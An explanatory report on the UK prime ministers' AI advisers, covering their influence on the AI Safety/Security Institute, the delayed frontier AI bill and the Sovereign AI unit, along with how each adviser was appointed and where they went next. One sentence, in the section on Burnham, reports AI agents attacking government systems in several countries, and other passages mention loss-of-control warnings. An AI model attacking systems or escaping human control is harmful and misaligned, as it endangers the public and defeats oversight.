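The advisers had more effect on how the government carried out its AI policy than on the policy's aims. Ian Hogarth helped hire researchers whom officials had feared they could not attract. Matt Clifford proposed a state unit that could invest in AI companies. Ministers at first weakened the proposal but later set up the unit. No published document connects an adviser to the repeated delay of Labour's promised AI bill, or to the renaming of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

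An adviser can easily get credit for something that would have happened anyway. One way to guard against this is to ask what the policy was before, what the adviser urged, what the government then did, and who else wanted the same thing. It is usually hardest to find out what the adviser urged, because advice to a prime minister is private and we mostly have to rely on advisers' public statements.

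### A state body that tests models

In April 2023 ministers planned to spend £100 million mainly on building AI and using it in public services. By November the government had an institute that tested AI models built by others. Hogarth had called for government oversight of AI companies before he took the job, so he presumably welcomed the change.

Others also wanted something like it. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, urged the government to strengthen the taskforce by having it report directly to the Prime Minister. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Sunak had met the heads of three leading AI companies in May 2023, before Hogarth started. Clifford later credited Sunak with deciding to hold the Bletchley summit and noticing that AI's abilities might be about to jump. However, Clifford was Sunak's envoy and would probably have said this out of loyalty, whoever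 had the idea.

Clifford had been advising on the taskforce since April, so the May meeting does not show that Sunak reached his views alone. No published account explains who persuaded whom that spring, so nobody outside government can separate Sunak's own wishes from his advisers' influence.

Hogarth's effect on the new body is easier to see. Emran Mian, the DSIT official who gave evidence with Clifford, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials had worried about attracting people with the right skills but had been "pleasantly surprised". He also said officials had got to know Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the international scientific report, through Hogarth's advisory board. Sunak could have set up a testing body without Hogarth, but it would probably have taken longer to build and had fewer leading scientists.

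### The turn to economic opportunity

Sunak was interested in growth too. The Institute for Government called him a "techno-optimist" in October 2023 and noted that he had begun his main speech on AI's risks by discussing its opportunities. After the 2024 election, growth became the main subject and safety received less attention.

Clifford's Action Plan helped ministers to explain this change but probably did not cause it. When Peter Kyle commissioned the plan, three weeks after the election, he asked only about opportunities. Clifford may have encouraged that focus, but there is no public evidence that he did.

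Clifford's influence on the details is clearer. He told the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026) that the plan's large section on AI "sovereignty" had seemed strange and niche when he wrote it. He argued that a country has a serious political problem if AI transforms its economy and it has no AI companies of its own. Ministers later acted on that argument by setting up the Sovereign AI unit.

The dates support Clifford's presentation of himself as ahead of his time, though he has an obvious reason to present himself that way. The unit already existed by July 2026, when sovereignty was a common concern. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reported growing public interest in sovereignty, and alarm in Europe after the United States temporarily limited access to its newest models.

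### The AI bill that kept moving

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The bill ministers had in mind would have turned the voluntary promises made at Bletchley into a legal duty. It would have required companies to submit large language models to the AISI for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*.

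| Date | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Ministers are expected to publish it before Christmas |
| January 2025 | In their response to the Action Plan, ministers promise to consult on a law |
| Early 2025 | Labour sources say the bill will not appear before the summer |
| Later in 2025 | Kyle plans a broader bill for the next session of Parliament, probably after May 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, plays down the need for a bill |
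| October 2026 | The government proposes powers over AI companies in a different bill, on cyber security |
| December 2026 | The government wants international agreement before it introduces an AI bill |

Concern about the United States seems to have been a major reason for the first delay. City AM reported that ministers did not want to discourage investment, especially from American technology companies. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the bill had not appeared because of criticism from JD Vance and Elon Musk.

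The next delay also had a domestic cause. After artists protested, ministers wanted to include copyright rules in the same bill, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. This tied the fairly narrow question of testing to a dispute that ministers still had not settled in March 2026.

In autumn 2026, Narayan gave a new reason for not introducing a bill. He argued that Britain had already in effect banned "superintelligence", meaning AI that could surpass human control, because the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and copyright law made training it illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright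 owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also does not address models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

There is little sign that Clifford wanted the delay. In the Action Plan he asked ministers to say quickly how they would regulate frontier models, though he warned against rules that would get in the way of AI's benefits. The bill was already late when he became the Prime Minister's adviser in January 2025, and it still had not appeared 16 months after he left. His successor, Jade Leung, helped run the institute that would have gained new powers from the bill. She spent more than 13 months in the post without getting the bill, so either she did not press for it or she failed to persuade ministers.

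Sunak had not legislated either. The Spectator reported that he rejected a "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Three prime ministers with different advisers have now put off a law on frontier AI. Their shared concern about investment and relations with Washington explains the delay better than any one adviser's views.

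The government has since sought some of the same powers elsewhere. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The government proposed the clause in October, a month after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the AISI test the model. That loss of access is the most obvious reason for the clause. The adviser's post was vacant by then, but Leung had left only weeks earlier and may have worked on the idea.

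An AI bill still seems some way off. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would first use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common standards.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day, along with a new team at the institute that would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

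In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better described the institute's work on serious dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought it matched what the public expected of such a body. Ministers told Parliament that the growth promised in the Action Plan would be impossible unless Britain dealt with AI's dangers (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), and they did not present the change as a retreat from risk.

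Many observers thought the Trump administration was the real reason for the new name. Axios (2025) connected it with the administration's move away from safety, and with Vance's remark in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". The timing fits, but no public document shows that the Americans asked for the change. Kyle may have had both reasons, since "security" described much of the institute's work and was a more welcome word in Washington.

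*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) overstates how much the institute's work changed. Kyle told Onwurah that the institute must also consider the dangers that models themselves pose when people do not keep them in check. In November 2026 its directors were still warning the Prime Minister about loss of control.

The institute did lose bias as a subject. Its researchers had presented work on bias at the Bletchley summit, but Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that other DSIT programmes would deal with them. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that frontier models could themselves be vulnerable to cyberattack.

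Clifford had been the Prime Minister's adviser for a month when Kyle announced the new name. But his plan had asked for more money for the institute and had not proposed renaming it, and in 2023 he had told MPs that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. Kyle's narrower remit went against that view. It was closer to the priorities of Hogarth, who still chaired the institute and had put national security first from the beginning. No published document shows that either man proposed the change.

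### Did people worried about catastrophe steer Sunak?

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, made this charge in a report just before the Bletchley summit. It said the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" (The Citizens, 2023) and included several followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Some of the movement's members give priority to preventing human extinction. The Citizens objected that the government was concentrating on a far-off apocalypse and neglecting the harm AI was already doing.

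Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first researchers, had received about $2.3 million from organisations connected with effective altruism. Paul Christiano, a member of its advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. The article also reported that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. DSIT did not respond to The Citizens' questions.

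More than 100 organisations and individuals made a related complaint in an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. According to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, they thought the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while a few companies tried to shape the rules.

The Citizens showed that the people around the taskforce had financial and personal ties to one another, but did not show that any of them changed Sunak's mind. In June, before the advisory board existed, Sunak had already announced that the companies had promised access to their models. Krueger stayed for only six months.

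It is also odd to accuse the same group of serving both the AI companies and people who want to restrain them. Byline Times argued that large companies benefit from talk of future disaster because it draws attention away from their present behaviour and can justify rules that keep out competitors. That motive is plausible, but the agreements at Bletchley were voluntary and so did not keep competitors out.

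Hogarth is a more likely influence, since he had set out his fears in the *Financial Times* that April. But Sunak acted on only part of what Hogarth had written. He funded research and testing but did not pass a law to slow the companies down.

Sunak defended taking the danger seriously, though he thought it unlikely to arrive soon. According to Computer Weekly, he said that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it happened.

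The critics also had some success. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, was scathing about the summit's guests but told PoliticsHome that the government had "listened to early concerns" about the narrow range of interests involved. The final declaration covered bias, privacy and human rights as well as catastrophe, so the people worried about extinction did not control the result, though they may have been influential in Downing Street.

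### Did investors and technology companies steer Starmer?

In 2024 some of Clifford's critics still thought he cared too much about safety. According to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, they told the *Financial Times* that he had too much influence for an unelected person. One found it "puzzling" that he could go from running the summit to more or less writing the government's AI strategy. By 2025 the main complaint was almost the opposite, that he and his industry were putting their own growth first.

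Democracy for Sale made the most detailed case. Entrepreneur First had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that Google helped to fund. Tom Shinner, Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer, sat on the coalition's board. The coalition supported the plan to let AI developers use copyrighted work without permission, and ministers met it about once a month on average to discuss AI regulation and copyright.

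Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer and film director, called the government's copyright consultation "fixed" in favour of AI companies. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, said many people in civil society were frustrated that they could not get the same access to ministers.

A spokesperson for the Startup Coalition replied that it represents start-ups, so people should not be surprised that it talks to the government. Clifford told Democracy for Sale that any conflict of interest had to be managed carefully, and that he believed DSIT's safeguards did this.

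Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, were more concerned with Labour's whole approach than with Clifford, and found it a strange mixture of "bullish and deferential". They warned that the approach could strengthen the largest technology companies and neglect the public. But they acknowledged that the Action Plan called for British companies to challenge Silicon Valley, which suggests that American companies did not control the plan.

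The charge was made again in September 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic. Tom Darling wrote in openDemocracy that more than a third of the Sovereign AI unit's funding had gone to companies whose ultimate owners were American, citing figures that his campaign group, The New Contract, had obtained through freedom of information requests. The figures are a good reason to doubt that the unit is achieving its purpose, but they don't show who influenced its decisions.

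Copyright is the best test of this charge, because Clifford and the Startup Coalition wanted a similar change in the law and Google stood to gain from it. Ministers at first favoured an exception for AI developers, but dropped it in March 2026 after a long campaign by artists. Good access may have helped the industry get its preferred option onto the government's list, but it wasn't enough to change the law.

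Technology companies lost other arguments too. Chatham House points out that Britain kept its digital services tax despite American pressure, and in June 2026 banned under-16s from social media. The absence of the AI bill is better evidence for the critics, since it spared the leading companies a legal duty to submit to testing. But ministers who are afraid of losing investment may give companies what they want without an adviser telling them to.

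### Did prime ministers choose advisers who already agreed with them?

Clifford worked on safety for Sunak and on growth for Starmer. If he had been setting the direction of policy, it should have changed less when the government did. His public statements suggest that he cared about both safety and growth throughout, rather than changing his mind between governments, so each prime minister could draw on the views that suited him. In November 2023 he told MPs that AI was "not a doom and gloom story" and that the government wanted to encourage innovation. In 2026, while arguing for faster growth, he told the BBC that he worried about AI concentrating wealth and power.

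Sunak also knew Hogarth's views, which Hogarth had set out in an essay published two months before his appointment. There may also have been a political motive, since The Spectator reported that some people in No. 10 thought technology could win Sunak credit.

Two 2026 articles from research institutes give the Prime Minister's AI advisers little role in shaping policy. Cavanaugh and Singer, writing for Carnegie, credit "multiple Conservative and Labour governments" with building Britain's strength in AI. Chatham House emphasises a two-decade habit of putting the relationship with Washington first. Neither article names any of the advisers. The omission is weak evidence because both articles are short and concern what Burnham should do, but both explain British policy by factors that lasted longer than any adviser's term.

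Burnham at first seemed to fit the same pattern as Sunak and Starmer. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him and that his team wanted to fit it into his existing plans for public services and the regions. His main advisers on AI included Josh Simons, an MP who had worked at Meta and wanted to regulate technology platforms as "utilities for democracy", and Antonio Weiss, a writer who favoured more technology in public services.

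By the end of November 2026, Burnham was promising to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. The AISI's directors had written to him the day before, but their letter cannot have given him the idea. Breese reports that he had already promised, at Labour's autumn conference, to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code. By early October he was also under pressure from the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had warned of human extinction, and from reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. The directors' advice probably made Burnham more worried about loss of control, but events had already begun to persuade him.

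## How did people get these posts, and where did they go next?

There is no public record of a competition for any of the AI posts that Ian Hogarth, Matt Clifford, Jonathan Black, Henry de Zoete and Jade Leung held. All of them except Hogarth had already worked for the government in some form, and most kept ties to it afterwards. De Zoete now runs the AISI, Leung is its vice-chair, and Black went back to national security. Ollie Ilott, whom the government chose in August 2026 to lead the new AI Taskforce, reached that post by a more ordinary civil service route.

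### Six careers

| Person | Earlier career | Position just before the post | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Founded Songkick; invested in AI companies | Partner at Plural, which he remained | No new government post announced |
| Matt Clifford | Co-founded Entrepreneur First | Head of Entrepreneur First and chair of ARIA | Anthropic |
| Jonathan Black | Treasury, Brexit talks, G7 and G20 sherpa | Fellow at Oxford, on leave from the civil service | Deputy National Security Adviser |
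| Henry de Zoete | Special adviser, Vote Leave, start-up founder | Non-executive board member at the Cabinet Office | Oxford fellowships, DSIT adviser, director of the AISI |
| Jade Leung | AI governance research, OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the AISI, which she remained | Vice-chair of the AISI; fellowship at Stanford |
| Ollie Ilott | Think tank, Brexit, Covid-19, No. 10, the AISI | Interim director general for AI in DSIT | Still leading the AI Taskforce, as far as is known |

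Hogarth and Clifford both started companies and then backed other founders. Hogarth also co-wrote the annual State of AI report, according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He had therefore followed the research closely before he had to hire researchers. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First in 2011, and the firm raised £130 million in 2022, as Edgar reported for the technology site DIGIT.

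Black had spent most of his career as an official. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black* lists him as private secretary to the Labour chancellors Gordon Brown and Alastair Darling, and press secretary to the Conservative chancellor George Osborne. He then became one of Britain's main Brexit negotiators, and was the Prime Minister's sherpa when Britain chaired the G7 in 2021. None of these jobs was mainly about AI, but the Bletchley summit needed someone who could get governments to agree on a text.

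De Zoete worked for Michael Gove and Vote Leave before co-founding Look After My Bills, which switched households to cheaper energy deals. On the television programme *Dragons' Den*, he sold 3% of the company for £120,000, which valued it at £4 million. The owner of the comparison site GoCompare bought the company in 2019. He has since invested in more than 100 start-ups, according to the government biography *Henry De Zoete*.

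Leung was the only one of the six who had specialised in AI policy before these posts existed. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She then led governance work at OpenAI. Her GovAI profile lists one publication on regulating frontier AI and another on testing models for extreme risks. Such testing later became the AISI's main work.

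Ilott was a researcher at the Institute for Government, then worked on Brexit in the civil service from 2017. He led the strategy team in the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce and then joined Sunak's private office. By 2026 his job in DSIT covered AI, online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology and robotics, according to London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot*.

Nate Burnikell, who helps run the AISI, had a similar career. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes his work on the Covid-19 Taskforce and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in Britain. He then became head of safety in Hogarth's taskforce. Both officials had already worked in teams the government set up quickly in a crisis, which was good preparation for a new AI unit with a summit a few months away.

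### How ministers chose them

Hogarth's selection is the hardest to explain. The government has not said who suggested him, who approached him or whether ministers considered anyone else. His *Financial Times* essay appeared two months before his appointment and may have brought him to Downing Street's attention, but no published document confirms this. The open call on Twitter came after his appointment and was for people to join his team.

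Clifford's route is easier to follow because each job led to another. He was helping to set up the taskforce in April 2023, became an envoy in August, and joined the AISI's advisory board on 3 November, the day after his envoy post officially ended. He was still on the board when Labour came to power and Peter Kyle asked him to write the Action Plan. Writing it made him the obvious person to advise on carrying it out. Ministers could judge him on his earlier work for the government, but nobody else had the same chance to prove themselves.

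Black had been the Prime Minister's sherpa until 2022, so he was well known in Downing Street. He was also available. Dunton (2023) reported in *Heywood Foundation names latest fellow* that he had begun special leave from the civil service that January to study how national security affects the economy. *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* praised both envoys' experience but did not explain how ministers had picked them.

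According to Trendall, de Zoete had also worked closely with Dominic Cummings, both for Gove and at Vote Leave, and he joined the Cabinet Office board in 2020, while Cummings was Boris Johnson's chief adviser. That connection may explain the board seat. It explains the AI job less well, because Cummings had left Downing Street more than two years earlier, and by 2023 de Zoete had his own record in government and business.

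De Zoete's later jobs came under Labour, so he was not relying only on Conservative friends. The Labour MP Josh Simons publicly welcomed his return in March 2026, and by July Simons was one of Burnham's main advisers on AI. De Zoete became director of the AISI in August. Simons's support may have helped, but there is no evidence that he was involved in the choice. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointment without mentioning a competition.

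Leung had worked at the AISI for almost two years when Starmer made her his adviser. Markson reported her appointment without mentioning any other candidates. The public also does not know how the government chose Ilott for the taskforce, but he was an unsurprising choice because he already ran AI policy in DSIT.

Ministers may have compared several people for each post in private, but people outside their circle had no way to apply.

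The government took a different approach when it hired a managing partner for its Sovereign AI fund. An MP asked how ministers would keep personal and political connections from deciding the appointment. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the recruitment had five stages and took three months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The envoys' whole appointment also lasted about three months.

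### What can someone do in 13 weeks?

| Person and post | Length of service |
|---|---|
| Clifford, summit envoy | 13 weeks |
| Clifford, lead reviewer | 6 weeks |
| Clifford, AI Opportunities Adviser | 28 weeks |
| Leung, Prime Minister's AI adviser | 13 months |
| Hogarth, chair of the taskforce and the AISI | Almost 30 months |

These figures use the official start and end dates, except that Clifford's time as adviser is counted up to when he left rather than to the later date in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. His three posts add up to about 48 weeks, spread over exactly two years. De Zoete is not in the table because the government has not published the month he started.

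A short appointment is easier for a busy person to accept. Clifford could work for the government without giving up Entrepreneur First, and he called his last year of work a "tour of duty", according to Hersey. A short appointment also suits a job with a natural end. The envoys' work was finished once the countries at Bletchley had signed the declaration, and officials could then take over the preparations for Seoul.

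Six weeks was a very short time to plan a country's AI policy. At the official estimate of four to eight days a month, Clifford would have spent 6 to 11 days on the review, though work on the plan continued well past September.

Short service also makes it hard to see a policy through. Clifford recommended a state unit that could invest in AI companies, but he left eight months before its main investment phase was due to start. If the unit had made poor investments, he would no longer have been in Downing Street to explain how they differed from what he had intended.

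Longer civil service careers don't guarantee that people stay in one job. Ilott left the AISI when he was promoted in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director that autumn, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Within a year Beaumont had returned to GCHQ and de Zoete had taken over. The institute had three directors in little more than 12 months, and for most of that time its chief technology officer was also working for the Prime Minister. But Ilott was still responsible for the institute in his new job at DSIT, so the government kept his knowledge of it.

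### Where they went next

While he was away from government AI work, de Zoete spent most of his time at Oxford, where he had fellowships at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Saïd Business School. He also sat on a Department of Health working group on data and technology for the NHS's ten-year plan. He was DSIT's part-time AI and investment adviser for only five months before he became director of the AISI, where he has his own staff and research programme.

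When Leung stepped back from her full-time jobs, she took a part-time fellowship alongside her new roles at the AISI and the AI Taskforce. The fellowship is at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office. This arrangement let her work less while the government kept some of her expertise.

Black went back to his fellowship after the summit, having been envoy for a few months. His report recommended a National Economic Security Centre where businesses and government could share information about international risks. It drew on a YouGov poll in which almost two-thirds of 600 business leaders wanted more of this sharing, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. He was then due to return to his old post of Deputy National Security Adviser, and Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black* later listed him in it.

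It is unclear whether Hogarth still chairs the AISI. His last published term ended in December 2025, and the government has not announced an extension or a successor. It did not name the chair when it made Leung vice-chair. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he remained a partner at Plural and chair of the quantum software company Phasecraft throughout, so he had less need than the others to find new work.

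Clifford is the only one of the six known to have gone on to work for a company that builds frontier models. Six people are too few to show whether these posts usually lead to such jobs, especially as two of them were career officials.

### Lessons for applicants

These careers may be a poor guide for anyone hoping to get a similar post, because there are only six of them and they all belong to people who got one. Three of the six had founded companies, but thousands of other founders never advised a prime minister, and nobody has published a list of the people ministers considered and rejected.

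The most common advantage was earlier work for the government, which did not have to be about AI. Black had negotiated on trade and security, Ilott had worked on Covid-19, and de Zoete had sat on a department's board. This experience showed ministers and senior officials that a person could work with them, and probably made them more likely to think of that person when they needed someone quickly.

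Hogarth, Clifford and de Zoete had also built organisations from almost nothing in business, and Leung had done so in research. That experience was useful to a government creating a taskforce, a summit and an institute in the same year, but it may matter less now that the AISI has an established staff.

Money is a more practical obstacle. Hogarth and Clifford could work unpaid because they had other income. A university researcher earning £50,000 a year who gave up one day a week to advise the Prime Minister would lose about £10,000 a year before tax, unless the university kept paying for that day. A researcher at a small charity might find it even harder. Unpaid posts therefore favour investors, business owners and people whose employers will lend them to the government.

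Officials also brought in AI governance researchers on secondment, below the level of the adviser and envoy posts. The register of Clifford's interests mentions one, a research scholar at GovAI who had spent time on secondment in DSIT and is included because they are a member of his family.

People without connections have a better chance at jobs that the government advertises. Recent examples include:

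- Government Chief AI Officer, which the Government Digital Service advertised in 2025 to lead its work on AI across the public sector;
- AI innovation director in the Cabinet Office, with pay of up to £163,000, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026);
- research and other jobs at the AI Security Institute, which invites applications through its website.

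The innovation director would encourage and track the use of AI across departments, and work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The advert appeared in July 2026, weeks before Burnham reorganised the Cabinet Office, so even a well-paid permanent job could change soon after someone applied for it.

A less senior job can also have a large effect. Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in DSIT when Hogarth arrived, and he helped to create the AISI. When he left the civil service in August 2024, Clifford wrote that "few people deserve more credit" for the government's progress on AI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Hogarth also thanked him and said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen.
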